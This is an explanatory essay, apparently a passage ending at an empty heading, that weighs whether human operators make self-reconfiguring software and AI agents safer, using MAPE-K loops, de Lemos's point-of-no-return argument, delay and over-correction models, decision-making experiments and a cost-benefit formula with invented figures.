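# Whether human oversight makes self-reconfiguring systems safer or less safe

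## Systems that reconfigure themselves and the people who watch them

A self-adaptive, or self-reconfiguring, system is a computer system that changes its own structure, components or settings while it runs, without a person telling it to each time. For example, cloud platforms start and stop servers as traffic changes, flight controls switch modes, and AI agents revise their plans partway through a task. A system's configuration consists of its active components, their connections and their settings at a given moment.

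The idea of systems that reconfigure themselves took hold in computing in the early 2000s, mainly because software had become too complex for people to manage. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) described databases and other software with hundreds of adjustable parameters that few people knew how to tune. They worked at IBM, which had warned in 2001 of a "looming software complexity crisis". They proposed that systems should manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. They expected software at first only to gather information for administrators, later to suggest actions, and eventually to make the lower-level decisions itself.

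The field began with a fairly low opinion of human supervision. In *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015) call it expensive and unreliable, since people make mistakes and have trouble reacting in time. Yet most self-adaptive systems in industry still involve people, often for safety. Whether those people make the systems safer is disputed. The computer scientist Rogério de Lemos calls the stage at which human involvement in operation is perceived to do more harm than good the "point of no return".

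### One adaptation, step by step

Engineers usually divide a self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system does the work users care about, such as serving an online shop's pages. The managing system monitors and changes it. Either part can fail on its own. The shop's servers may fail while the managing software responds correctly, or healthy servers may perform poorly because someone set a bad threshold in the managing software.

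The standard design for the managing part is the MAPE-K loop, which Kephart and Chess set out in their article. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, plus the knowledge those steps share. A web shop under rising load shows how the loop works. The figures in this example come from the description in *POLARIS* (2025) of SWIM, a simulated web application that researchers use to test adaptation methods.

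In the monitoring step, which comes first, the managing system measures the response time and how busy each server is. As more requests arrive, they wait longer in the queue and the response time rises. The analysis step then compares the response time with a goal. In the *POLARIS* set-up, a response time above 0.75 seconds triggers a change.

Planning means picking a remedy, and SWIM has two. The managing system can start another server, if one is available, or turn down a "dimmer". *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties* (2020), which uses a similar auction website as its example, describes the dimmer as a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much optional content, such as recommendations of related products, the pages include. An extra server costs money to run, and showing less optional content loses revenue. An elaborate planner weighs the two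 against each other. In the simplest systems, according to *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (2021), planning is just a rule that ties an action to a condition.

Suppose the plan is to add a server. The execute step sends the command, but a new server in SWIM takes 60 seconds to come up. For that minute the site may be as slow as before, even though the managing system has already made the right change. This is one reason the loop includes stored knowledge, the K in its name. Without a record that a server is on its way, the next pass through the loop would detect the same slow pages and could add another server.

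Commercial systems have the same difficulty. Kubernetes is a widely used tool for running software across many machines. Its documentation page *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* explains that the tool scales the number of running copies of a program by the ratio of the current reading to the desired one. If processors run at 90% and the target is 60%, the ratio is 1.5, so four copies become six. Newly started copies give misleading readings, so the tool has special rules for them. By default, it allows 30 seconds for judging whether a copy is ready and five minutes for its initial processor readings.

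Some systems have another loop on top of this one. *Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems through Feedback Loops* (Brun, Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues, 2009) describes a web server farm where a fast loop reacts to bursts of traffic while a slower loop adjusts the control rule the fast loop follows. Because the rule can change, an operator who learned it last month may not know the current version.

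### Settings, structures and configurations nobody designed

Turning the dimmer changes a setting but leaves the same parts connected in the same way, whereas adding a server changes the system's structure. In *Composing adaptive software*, McKinley, Sadjadi and colleagues (2004) distinguish tuning a program's variables from exchanging its algorithms or structural components for others that better fit the current environment. Such exchanges need not involve hardware. SWITCH, the other test system in *POLARIS*, detects objects in images and swaps one machine learning model for another to trade speed against accuracy.

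It matters more to an overseer whether the possible configurations were known in advance. *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning* (2023) describes a health-care application that assembles itself from interchangeable services. It has 13,500 possible configurations (5 × 10 × 10 × 3 × 3 × 3), and according to the paper, it is practically infeasible for an operator to switch between services by hand as conditions change. But the set is fixed. Machine learning narrows the options the system chooses from without adding new ones. Engineers can, at least in principle, examine the list before the system goes live and rule out dangerous configurations.

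Other systems can end up in configurations that were on no list. McKinley and colleagues already envisaged programs that adopt new algorithms for problems their developers had not foreseen. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have made this much easier. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, includes planners that analyse their failures, summarise what worked and reuse it later as a "skill". The clearest example is an AI agent that edits its own memory or writes itself new tools. (An agent here is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages.) After a month of work, its configuration includes notes and tools that no engineer specified, and a second copy given different tasks will have different ones. Tests from before the launch cannot have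 covered either configuration. This strengthens the case for human oversight but also makes it harder, because the overseer has no list of approved configurations to check against.

### What people do in these systems

People can take part at any point in the loop. Cámara and colleagues distinguish three roles. A person can provide information, for instance by reporting an anomaly that no sensor picks up. A person can also help choose the adaptation or carry it out. Cámara and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when an operator's help is worth having.

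Their example of the last role comes from software that collects data from wind and solar plants. When new devices join the network and the existing computers are full, the system needs another computer. An operator can add one manually by working out which devices need a place, deciding which fit on running machines, restarting those machines and then deploying the new one, but this is slow. The automated version is faster but cruder, because it can attach only new devices to the added computer and cannot move the old ones. Which method is preferable depends on how long the plant can wait.

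A fourth role is the supervisor, who watches the system's decisions and steps in when one looks wrong. One person may hold several roles in a single shift. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes a fleet of emergency-response drones whose operators can change a mission's goals while it runs and take over a drone with a hand-held radio controller.

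Engineers and lawyers more often describe a person's position in terms of "the loop". With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes when each position is suitable. Approval suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision suits cases where a person may not decide fast enough to approve each step. Leaving people out may be right where regular communication is impossible.

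People use these phrases loosely for very different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the system produces no output, the person is in the loop and works as a "gate". If the system carries on, the person is on the loop and works as a "switch". A distracted operator blocks a change when the screen reads "approve this change" but lets it through when the screen reads "this change takes effect in 30 seconds unless you cancel", even though the two screens may look almost alike. A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it has become.

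The test applies to each decision separately, and one person can be in the loop for some decisions and on it for others. Baum and Laux use the example of a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A person may still have some control over the braking by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. So readers learn little from being told that a system "has a human in the loop" unless they know which decision is meant.

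### What practitioners want from people, and what they fear

The best evidence on industrial practice comes from *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, a survey by Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022). It received 184 valid responses, 100 of them from people who had worked with concrete self-adaptive systems. The most common kinds of adaptation were automatic scaling, as in the web shop, and automatic tuning of settings. Only 19 of the 100 said that most of their organisation's solutions were fully automated, while 31 said semi-automated, 47 reported a mixture, and one chose "other" and wrote "fully-automated till first incident."

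When asked how they come to trust such systems, respondents mentioned extensive testing 58 times, monitoring and alerts during operation 27 times and human supervision 22 times. Some regard supervision as temporary ("Human supervision until confident"). A companion paper by Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022), draws on an earlier batch of 113 responses and is more definite about people's role. It reports that practitioners want humans on the loop. They prefer people to supervise, to make the system trustworthy and prevent its misuse or disuse, because a person who takes part in every adaptation becomes a bottleneck.

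Of the 100 experienced respondents, 52 said they at least sometimes faced risks when building these systems, including incorrect behaviour, bad thresholds, outages and rising costs. A few answers concerned human oversight. One respondent worried about losing manual control for the sake of automation, and another observed that as the system grows more complex "fewer people understand all details of its behaviour". A third pointed out that a series of automatic actions, each acceptable on its own, can end in a worse outage than the original fault would have caused. An overseer who judged the actions one at a time would miss this problem.

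The survey is good evidence of what practitioners do and believe, but it does not show that supervision works, because it recorded whether people trust a supervised system and did not measure how often supervisors prevented or caused a failure. The researchers also recruited through their own professional networks, so the sample may lean towards companies with an interest in the subject.

### What "safer" means

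An overseer makes a system safer if the system causes fewer or smaller harms with the overseer than it would without one in the same conditions. The comparison is with the unsupervised system, not with a flawless operator or with doing the whole job by hand. Where a person has to approve each change, the unsupervised system is one that carries out its own proposals without approval.

Whether oversight makes a system safer depends on the harms the overseer causes as well as those the overseer prevents. An operator intervenes by stopping, changing or replacing what the system is doing. An intervention is needless if the system was acting correctly, as when an operator cancels the web shop's new server because the site still looks slow. Delay is also a harm if customers cannot load a page while a change waits for approval. Suppose an operator prevents one outage a year that would have hit 100,000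 customers, but causes ten that hit 500 customers each. The shop has nine more outages a year than it would without the operator, but 95,000 fewer customers suffer one. By that measure the operator makes the shop safer, though the operator would make it less safe if the outage sizes were reversed.

Baum and Laux stress that to be effective, an overseer in the right position also needs the ability, information and authority to use it. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims of companies that pollute. They also see a legal incentive behind it, because some protections in European data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a nominal human reviewer can take a system outside them. They advise anyone who sees the phrase applied to a working decision system to ask what effect the person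 has and whether there is evidence of it.

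## Why an operator who sees only a snapshot can do harm

In aviation, the point of no return is the point after which a plane can no longer get back to where it took off. De Lemos, in *Human in the Loop* (2020), a three-page position paper, applied the phrase to self-adaptive software. His first example is a driver in an autonomous car who sees what looks like danger and brakes in the middle of a critical manoeuvre, possibly causing a serious accident. The driver may have misread the traffic, but de Lemos is more interested in how the same press on the pedal can have different results in different software configurations. He does not expect drivers to have that information.

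### The argument in steps

De Lemos does not number his premises, but his reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. The effect of an operator's action depends on the system's configuration at the time.
2. After several adaptations, the operator may be unable to see which configuration the system is in or to retrace how it got there.
3. An operator who does not know the configuration cannot reliably predict what an action will do.
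4. A self-adaptive system calls for a person when it reaches a condition it cannot handle, which may be after many such adaptations.
5. Therefore the operator's action may misfire just when the system depends on it, and at some point the system becomes too obscure for people to take part in operating it.

In the web shop, a new server needs 60 seconds to start. Suppose an operator sees slow pages and three running servers. The managing software may have started a fourth server 50 seconds ago, or a fault may have stopped it from starting any. If the display shows only running servers, the operator can't tell which has happened. Adding a server is the right repair if there is a fault, but it wastes money if the fourth server is already starting.

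History matters because real displays leave things out, and the operator can often use the last few minutes to work out what is missing. With a complete description of the present, including commands still under way, the operator could identify the situation without any history.

According to de Lemos, a system's obscurity depends on its degree of "selfness", not its adaptability. He does not define selfness, but he seems to mean how far the system manages itself. On that reading, a cloud service that changes its number of servers every minute is very adaptable but still easy to follow. An AI agent that has rewritten two of its own tools has changed less often, but an operator may find it much harder to understand.

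The argument has two weaknesses. The first is that some actions have much the same effect in every configuration. Turning off the web shop's optional content reduces the load whether or not another server is about to be added, so an operator can do it without knowing which is the case.

The more serious gap in the argument is that an intervention that may misfire does not necessarily do more harm than good. In the braking example, the car was in the middle of a manoeuvre it could presumably have finished, so leaving it alone was a good option. But when a system raises an alarm because it cannot cope, leaving it alone may be disastrous, and a badly informed operator may still be better than nobody. De Lemos uses both situations to support the same conclusion. The operator of the failing system probably knows less about its configuration, but also has less to lose by acting. For failing systems,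 the argument holds only if the system can fail acceptably without a person, as a car can if it is able to pull over and stop by itself.

His evidence comes from aviation, mainly the loss of Air France Flight 447 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. By his account, the pilots were acting on a wrong or incomplete picture of the aircraft. He concludes from the 737 MAX that operators need "configuration awareness", meaning they need to know which configuration the system is in now.

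### Perceived harm and actual risk

De Lemos defines the point of no return twice. At the start of the paper, he bases it on perceived harm. Later, writing about cars, he places it where the risk of giving drivers the controls exceeds the risk of removing people from the control loop completely.

These definitions can give different answers. After a widely publicised crash in which a driver overrode the car, the public may see drivers as the danger even if they still prevent more crashes than they cause. Passengers may also keep wanting a steering wheel for years after letting people steer has begun to cause more deaths than it prevents. De Lemos also does not specify whose perception counts, and a manufacturer, a regulator and a passenger could easily disagree.

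He probably intends both meanings. His premises about configurations concern actual risk, while his closing questions are partly about acceptance. He asks what assurances would give people the confidence to remove steering wheels and pedals, and what software engineers would have to show certification bodies. Someone deciding whether a particular system should have an overseer needs to compare the actual risks.

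On this reading the name is a little misleading, since a system can pass the point in either direction. A clearer display may make a harmful operator useful again, and so may a badly tested software update that makes the automation worse. Going back is difficult only if the controls have been removed. A self-driving car may also be past the point for emergency braking but well short of it for choosing a route.

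### How sure the operator has to be

A small calculation shows how much the configuration can matter. Suppose an override removes 10 units of harm if the system is in configuration A but adds 30 units if it is in configuration B. Both figures compare the override with leaving the system alone. If the operator believes that the system is in A with probability p, the expected saving is

10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30.

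This is positive only if p is greater than 0.75, so the override is beneficial on average only when the operator is more than 75% sure of A. More generally, if a correct override prevents a loss of G and a mistaken one causes a loss of L, the operator's confidence must be above L / (G + L).

An operator who is usually right can still do harm on average. If an override prevents 10 units of harm in configuration A and adds 30 otherwise, an operator who overrides whenever A is 70% likely adds 2 units of harm on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2). With a reliable indicator of the configuration, the same operator would override only in A and prevent an average of 7 units per occasion. Without the indicator, the best policy is to do nothing, so the indicator is worth the full 7 units, even though it changes neither the system nor the operator's skill.

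Operators usually form their expectations during normal running, but the odds of the system being in each configuration may be very different when an alarm sounds. Suppose the system spends 900 of every 1,000 hours in A and 100 in B. It raises an alarm in 1% of the hours in A and 9% of the hours in B, so each produces nine alarms. An operator used to seeing A nine times out of ten would expect an override to prevent 6 units of harm on average. But when an alarm sounds, A is only 50% likely, and an override adds 10 units of harm on average. This is why De Lemos's point about when systems call for help matters. If alarms come mostly from unusual configurations, experience of the usual one is a poor guide to whether an override will help.

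### Correcting a system that was only fluctuating

An operator who knows the configuration can still do damage by reacting to chance. For example, a process may be on target on average, with readings that scatter randomly around the target. After each reading, a conscientious operator shifts the setting by the full error in the opposite direction, lowering it by 3 if the reading was 3 too high.

Let s be the distance of the setting from its correct value, and let e be the random error in a reading, with variance σ² and no connection between one error and the next. Reading number t then misses the target by

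x(t) = s(t) + e(t).

The operator subtracts that miss from the setting, so the next setting is

s(t+1) = s(t) − x(t) = −e(t).

The next reading misses by

x(t+1) = e(t+1) − e(t).

The variances of independent errors add even when one error is subtracted from the other, so the operator has doubled the variance of the readings from σ² to σ² + σ² = 2σ². Errors that would have been +3, −2, +4 and −1 become +3, −5, +6 and −5. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this effect by dropping marbles through a funnel at a target and moving the funnel after every miss, which is why people call it Deming's funnel.

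Smaller corrections do less damage. If the operator corrects only a fraction k of each error, the variance settles at 2σ² / (2 − k), which is 11% above the original for k = 0.2 and 33% above it for k = 0.5. But no positive value of k improves on leaving a stable process alone.

This assumes that the process is stable. If a fault has pushed the average up by 3, the error will stay until somebody corrects it, so the operator is right to do so. The operator can't tell these cases apart from the latest reading, however accurate it is. A record of the last twenty readings would usually be enough, since a real shift persists and random errors cancel out.

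### Correcting with old data

Readings also reach operators late. Atay (1997) notes in *Stability, Feedback, and Delays* that engineers can often neglect such delays, but that in biological or large socio-economic systems the delays can significantly change how the whole system behaves.

Let x(t) be the distance from the target at time t. The operator pushes the system back towards the target at a speed proportional to the error on the screen, but the screen shows the error as it was τ minutes ago:

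x′(t) = −k x(t − τ).

Here x′(t) is the rate at which the error changes and k is the strength of the correction. At k = 0.2 per minute, an operator who sees an error of 10 units reduces it by 2 units a minute.

Without a delay, the error fades smoothly for any positive k. With a delay, the operator keeps correcting after the error has gone, because the screen still shows it, and drives the system past the target. The same thing then happens in the other direction. Whether these swings die out depends on k multiplied by τ.

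To find the limit, look for a swing that neither grows nor shrinks, such as x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω is the speed of the swing. Its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt). According to the equation, this must equal −k cos(ωt − ωτ) at every moment. A cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the two sides match if ωτ = π/2 and ω = k. Putting these together gives

kτ = π/2 ≈ 1.57.

This is the smallest value of kτ at which a steady swing can exist. Swings shrink below this value and grow above it. At this value, the data is exactly a quarter of a cycle old, so the operator pushes hardest just as the true error passes through zero.

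If an operator corrects at a rate of k = 0.2 per minute using data that is 5 minutes old, kτ is 1. The system swings about once every 23 minutes, and each swing is less than a quarter of the size of the one before. If the data is 10 minutes old and the operator corrects at the same rate, kτ is 2. Each swing then takes about 38 minutes and is nearly twice as large as the last. At this rate, the swings shrink only if the data is less than about 7.9 minutes old. An operator who has only 10-minute-old data must correct at less than 0.157 per minute for the swings to shrink.

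Self-adaptive systems have an additional problem because the managing software also makes corrections. Suppose the software acts on 5-minute-old data with a strength of 0.2, and an operator watching the same data adds a correction of equal strength. The combined strength is 0.4, so kτ is 2 and the swings grow, even though either could have controlled the system safely alone. An operator can cause this instability by repeating a correction that used to work, if the software was passive in these conditions before but has since switched to a more active mode.

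Real systems have more than one variable, and their delays vary, so the figure of 1.57 isn't reliable for a real plant, but stronger corrections still require fresher data.

### How people cope with delays

The operators in these calculations follow a fixed rule, whereas real people can notice that something is going wrong and adjust. Psychologists have used simulated tasks to study how well people do this. Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three delays: dead time, before a system starts to respond to a decision; the time constant, which is how long the decision needs to take effect; and information delay, before the person learns of that effect. All three look the same to the person waiting for a result, but each requires a different response.

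The experiment closest to de Lemos's scenario is the cold-store task, which the psychologists Reichert and Dörner published in 1988. *Oh no, the forest is burning!* (Smith, Hermida and Güss, 2022) describes a version in which the participant manages a supermarket whose automatic cooling control has broken down, so the goods will spoil unless someone regulates the temperature by hand. The only control is a wheel with a scale from 0 to 200. The target is 4 °C, and the temperature responds to the wheel late and not in proportion. Participants practise for three minutes and then have 100 eight-second cycles, about 13 minutes in total. The score is the total deviation from 4 °C.

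In the original study of the cold-store task, only about 20% of participants coped adequately, and *Cultural differences in dynamic decision-making strategies in a non-linear, time-delayed task* (2011) confirmed that figure with participants from five countries. Cautious adjustment worked best and swinging the wheel between extremes worked worst, as one would expect from the equation with the delay. *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* (Holt and Osman, 2017) reviews computer models of such behaviour. A model of the cold-store task reproduces how people gradually improve by making small changes to a simple rule after failed attempts. An operator who has just taken over from a failed controller may not have enough time to learn this way.

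Brehmer's own experiments used simulated forest fires. In Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done*, ten students each fought 28 fires on a map of 18 by 18 squares with eight fire-fighting units. Fires near the base needed one unit, but the students sent an average of 3.2. Distant fires needed four, because they spread while the units were travelling, and the students sent about the right number, an average of 4.2. They also lost an average of 5.7 squares to each distant fire, when correct commands from the starting positions would have kept the loss to 4.

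Students in the first experiment had tried to make the problem easier by spreading their units across the map before any fire broke out. When Brehmer and Nählinder prevented this in a second experiment with 40 other students, these students, unlike the first group, did not distinguish between fires that needed different numbers of units.

Brehmer and Elg then gave 46 students a simpler choice between sending one unit and sending two. They practised on 60 fires, learning after each whether they had made the best decision, and then faced 30 more without feedback. Students who had practised mostly on two-unit fires sent two units to 49% of the test fires that needed only one. They made the opposite mistake, sending one unit where two were needed, in only 8% of cases. Students who had practised mostly on one-unit fires made the first mistake in 16% of cases and the second in 27%.

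Brehmer and Elg call the students' rule "better safe than sorry". The rule makes sense for fires, because sending an unnecessary fire engine costs some money, while failing to send a needed one can mean losing the forest. But it is a bad rule for using an override that adds 30 units of harm when it is wrong and prevents 10 when it is right.

Travelling fire engines are also an easy delay to handle, because participants can watch them move. Brehmer and Nählinder summarise earlier experiments by Brehmer in which people had much more trouble with dead time and late reports. They suggest this may be because people can see a time constant, such as an engine's travel time, but have to infer the other delays. Operators of self-reconfiguring software usually have to infer delays too, because the screen shows no progress while a new server starts up unless a designer has added an indicator.

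Few of these studies compared people's results with what would have happened if they had left the system alone. An exception is Diehl's *Participatory Simulations as Training Tools*, in which eight managers at a training seminar ran a simulated technology company for 50 quarters at a time. New equipment arrived four quarters after they ordered it, and customers took about two quarters to notice a change in delivery times. A player who only replaced worn-out equipment would finish with assets of $83 million. The managers knew this figure, and knew that the best score would win $50. Most of their games ended below $83 million, and three of the eight managers never reached it. Only one seems to have clearly understood the role of delivery times, in the last few of 16 games.

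The evidence is mixed. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, asked people to adjust a factory's production to changing sales, where production also affected sales after a delay of zero, two or four periods. Nine people completed all 13 versions. The length of the delay had no measurable effect on their results, although a stronger link between production and sales made them worse. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The result may also be due to the study's design, because Diehl told participants the length of the delay before each trial, while people in the cold store had to discover it. If so, much of the harm comes from delays that people do not know about, which designers can address.

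*Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* reports that people improved on average as they repeated a market simulation, but complex feedback hurt their performance as much as it had at first.

Most of the people in these experiments were students with minutes or hours of practice, while a plant operator may have years. None of the simulated systems changed its own structure during the task. The results support the premise that people act badly on partial and late information, but they do not show how trained operators would do. Only the company game showed that people did worse than no intervention at all. In the cold store, for instance, people managed the temperature clumsily, but the alternative was a broken thermostat.

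### Objections to the argument

A natural reply to de Lemos is that obscurity is a design choice, since engineers can record how the system reached its present configuration and show operators the changes. Andresen and Schmid, in *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System*, argue that a graph of past values should help in the cold-store task because people don't have to remember the values and can see patterns from which to work out a strategy. Atkins, Wood and Rutgers, in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, found that people controlled a simulated inventory better with graphs than with tables, although the group with tables showed stronger signs of learning.

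De Lemos would accept part of this, since he asks that a system's reasons for its decisions be explainable to a person. His argument is best read as applying to systems whose designers have not provided such explanations or cannot. But a record is useful only if operators can understand it in the time available. The managers in Diehl's company game could call up a chart of every variable at any moment and take as long as they liked, and most of their games still ended worse than if they had done nothing. A month of changes in an AI agent's memory is also much harder to chart than a temperature.

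Another objection is that the system's information about itself may be wrong, since the managing software also relies on sensors and stored records, and either can be faulty. A person with a separate source of information, such as a view through the windscreen, may notice what the software cannot. De Lemos observes that a car's computer and its driver may perceive quite different things and treats this as a source of conflict, but it is equally a reason to have two observers.

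The operator may not know which readings to believe. Suppose the display reads "configuration A" and such readings are correct 95% of the time, well above the 75% needed for the override. If the fault that triggered the alarm also corrupted the display, the reading may be correct much less often when the operator has to rely on it. A second observer helps if the two observers do not depend on the same sensors.

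People also know things that no sensor measures. Elkhatib and Elhabbash (2021), in *If a System is Learning to Self-adapt, Who's Teaching?*, cite de Lemos's paper and agree that automation is succeeding in pushing people out of the loop, but they think people must keep some role. A factory's controller may have no data on a strike by the workforce, and a car's software may not detect that the road markings in a rural area are too patchy to rely on. They also see a role for people in ethical questions, in grave decisions such as pronouncing a patient dead, and in regularly checking whether the system's goals are still the right ones.

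Some of these examples are dated, since a language model that reads the news could find out about the strike, but the question of whether the goals are still right remains relevant. Most of the examples don't require a person to take control, however. Somebody can tell the factory's software about the strike, or change its goals, without overriding it. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against removing people altogether than for giving them an override. Elkhatib and Elhabbash also expect that the most popular systems will eventually be those that learn both their options and their choices while running. If they are right, operators will find configurations harder to recognise, which strengthens de Lemos's second premise.

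Ashley Nunes, Bryan Reimer and Joseph Coughlin took the opposite position on cars in their 2018 *Nature* article, *People must retain control of autonomous vehicles*. De Lemos cites it in the sentence where he compares the risk of giving drivers the controls with the risk of removing them. This is consistent, because people can agree that the two risks should be compared but disagree about which is greater, or agree that drivers should keep control today and expect this to change. De Lemos gives no figures for either risk, so his paper cannot settle whether drivers of any existing car should keep control.

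People can also control a vehicle without steering it. *Automated Vehicles*, by Calvert, Johnsen and George, proposes a framework of "Meaningful Human Control" to keep automated vehicles safe, manageable and responsible, and discusses manufacturers, road authorities and regulators working together to achieve it.

### A say without the controls

Four years after his position paper, de Lemos co-wrote *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems* (Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for preserving people's influence over self-adaptive systems. The paper considers everyone a system affects, such as the patients in a hospital, rather than focusing on its operators. It distinguishes "hard ethics" (laws and established social norms) from "soft ethics" (the moral preferences of individuals and groups).

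The design places two pieces of software between a person and the system. The Connector belongs to the person, who controls it entirely. It stores their preferences and negotiates for them. The Mediator checks that the system complies with the law and looks for compromises between different people's preferences and the system's needs. A neutral outside body audits the whole arrangement, especially the Mediator.

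Boltz and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that registers patients in an emergency department and measures their vital signs, while a planning system decides who needs treatment first. Through the Connector, a patient could offer their place in the queue to an elderly patient with similar or lower priority. The Mediator would check the offer against the triage rules and arrange the exchange. Clinicians could record overtime preferences in the same way. The hospital's ethics committee would act as the auditor.

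The patient in this example does not need to know how the planning software is configured. Boltz and colleagues describe their aim as letting people and systems react to changes without explicit awareness or formal approval of each one. Relying on preferences avoids the snapshot problem, because a preference such as "treat the older patient first" means the same in every configuration, whereas the effect of an override may vary. This is also compatible with the 2020 paper, since someone could accept that people should stop operating a system and still want them to decide what it is for.

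But the proposal's Connectors would also let people intervene, and Boltz and colleagues want a fallback that may go as far as blocking the system. Whoever uses that fallback in an emergency will be in much the same position as de Lemos's driver. The Connectors and Mediators must also adapt themselves whenever the system, the law or people's values change, so people would have more self-reconfiguring software to understand.

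The design has no working version yet and has not been tested. The open questions that Boltz and colleagues list include who would own and run the Connectors and Mediators, how to translate moral preferences into software, how to stop people from abusing the system, and whether anyone would use these tools.

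## Calculating whether an operator makes the system safer

De Lemos gave no figures for the risks of keeping people at the controls and of removing them. For a particular system, six quantities are enough to compare the two. They describe a single action by the system, such as adding a server:

- q is the chance that the action is harmful.
- h is the chance that the operator intervenes successfully when the action is harmful.
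- f is the chance that the operator intervenes when the action is harmless, which is a needless intervention.
- B is the harm that a successful intervention avoids.
- C is the harm that a needless intervention causes.
- K is the standing cost of having an operator, such as delay, spread over every action.

The operator prevents harm only if the action is harmful and the intervention works, which is true of a fraction qh of all actions. Needless interventions make up a fraction (1 − q)f. The net benefit per action is therefore

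qhB − (1 − q)fC − K.

The operator makes the system safer if the result is positive and less safe if it is negative.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an earlier test of this kind to help designers choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures. It uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the benefits and harms of their decisions, and how often failures occur. Here the automation stays in place with or without a person, so q accounts for its errors and we only need to calculate what the person adds.

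All the harms have to be in the same unit, and someone has to decide what counts as harmful before counting errors. For example, *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) points out that researchers have to choose a standard of fairness before they can study how well people detect unfair outputs.

### A web shop with invented figures

Suppose that the software managing a web shop often changes the shop's configuration, and that an operator can cancel any change. One change in 100 is harmful and would lose the shop 100 orders. The operator stops 60% of the harmful changes but also cancels 5% of the harmless ones, which loses 10 orders each time. Delay costs nothing for now, so K = 0. With these invented figures, the net benefit is

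0.01 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.99 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.6 − 0.495 = +0.105 orders per change.

Over 10,000 changes, the operator stops 60 harmful ones, saving 6,000 orders, and cancels 495 harmless ones, losing 4,950. About nine in ten of the interventions are needless, so someone who reviewed only the interventions could easily conclude that the operator was unhelpful, but the shop is 1,050 orders better off.

The table shows what happens when some of the figures change.

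| Invented case | q | h | f | C | Harm avoided | Harm added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator knows the configuration | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.495 | +0.105 |
| After an unseen reconfiguration | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| System improves, operator stays as at first | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.4995 | −0.44 |
| Unseen reconfiguration, cheap interventions | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.099 | +0.20 |

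The second row shows de Lemos's scenario, in which the software has reconfigured itself without the operator noticing. As a result, the operator catches half as many harmful changes and cancels twice as many harmless ones. The shop now loses 0.69 more orders per change with an operator than without one.

In the third row, the operator is as good as at the start, but the software makes a tenth as many harmful changes. The operator therefore has less harm to prevent, but can still do just as much harm by intervening needlessly. A manager could easily miss this, because the total loss falls from 0.895 orders per change to 0.54, and might give the oversight some of the credit. Without the operator, the loss would be 0.1. Needless interventions cause more than nine-tenths of the 0.54.

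### How good the operator has to be

With K = 0, the operator breaks even when the harm avoided equals the harm added:

qhB = (1 − q)fC.

Dividing both sides by qfB gives the condition for a positive benefit:

h / f > (1 − q)C / (qB).

The left side is how many times more likely the operator is to stop a harmful change than to cancel a harmless one. The right side depends only on the system and the stakes, and in the shop it is 9.9. The operator's ratio is 12 at first and 3 after the unseen reconfiguration. When the software improves tenfold, the required ratio rises to 99.9. An operator who still stops 60% of harmful changes could then cancel no more than 0.6% of harmless ones and still make the system safer.

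The same inequality, solved for q and with K put back, shows how unreliable a system has to be before an operator is worth having:

q > (fC + K) / (hB + fC).

Without losses from delay, the operator who knows the configuration helps if more than 0.83% of changes are harmful, and the confused operator helps if more than 3.2% are. This quantifies the gap in de Lemos's argument about systems that call for help. If q is 20% when an alarm sounds, even the confused operator saves 5.2 orders per change (0.2 × 0.3 × 100 − 0.8 × 0.10 × 10). The saving shrinks or disappears if the breakdown also makes h and f much worse.

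Most operators will be up to date some of the time and out of date the rest. If a fraction u of changes come while the shop's operator is out of date, the average benefit is

0.105(1 − u) − 0.69u = 0.105 − 0.795u,

which reaches zero at u ≈ 0.13. So losing track for about one change in eight is enough to cancel out everything the operator achieves in the other seven. An operator who knew when they were out of date could stand back at those times and keep most of the benefit.

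The loss K matters most when a person has to approve every change, because harmless changes have to wait too. If waiting loses the shop one order in every ten changes, K is 0.1 and the original benefit of 0.105 almost disappears. Practitioners warned about this bottleneck in the survey by Weyns and colleagues.

### Interventions that are cheap to undo

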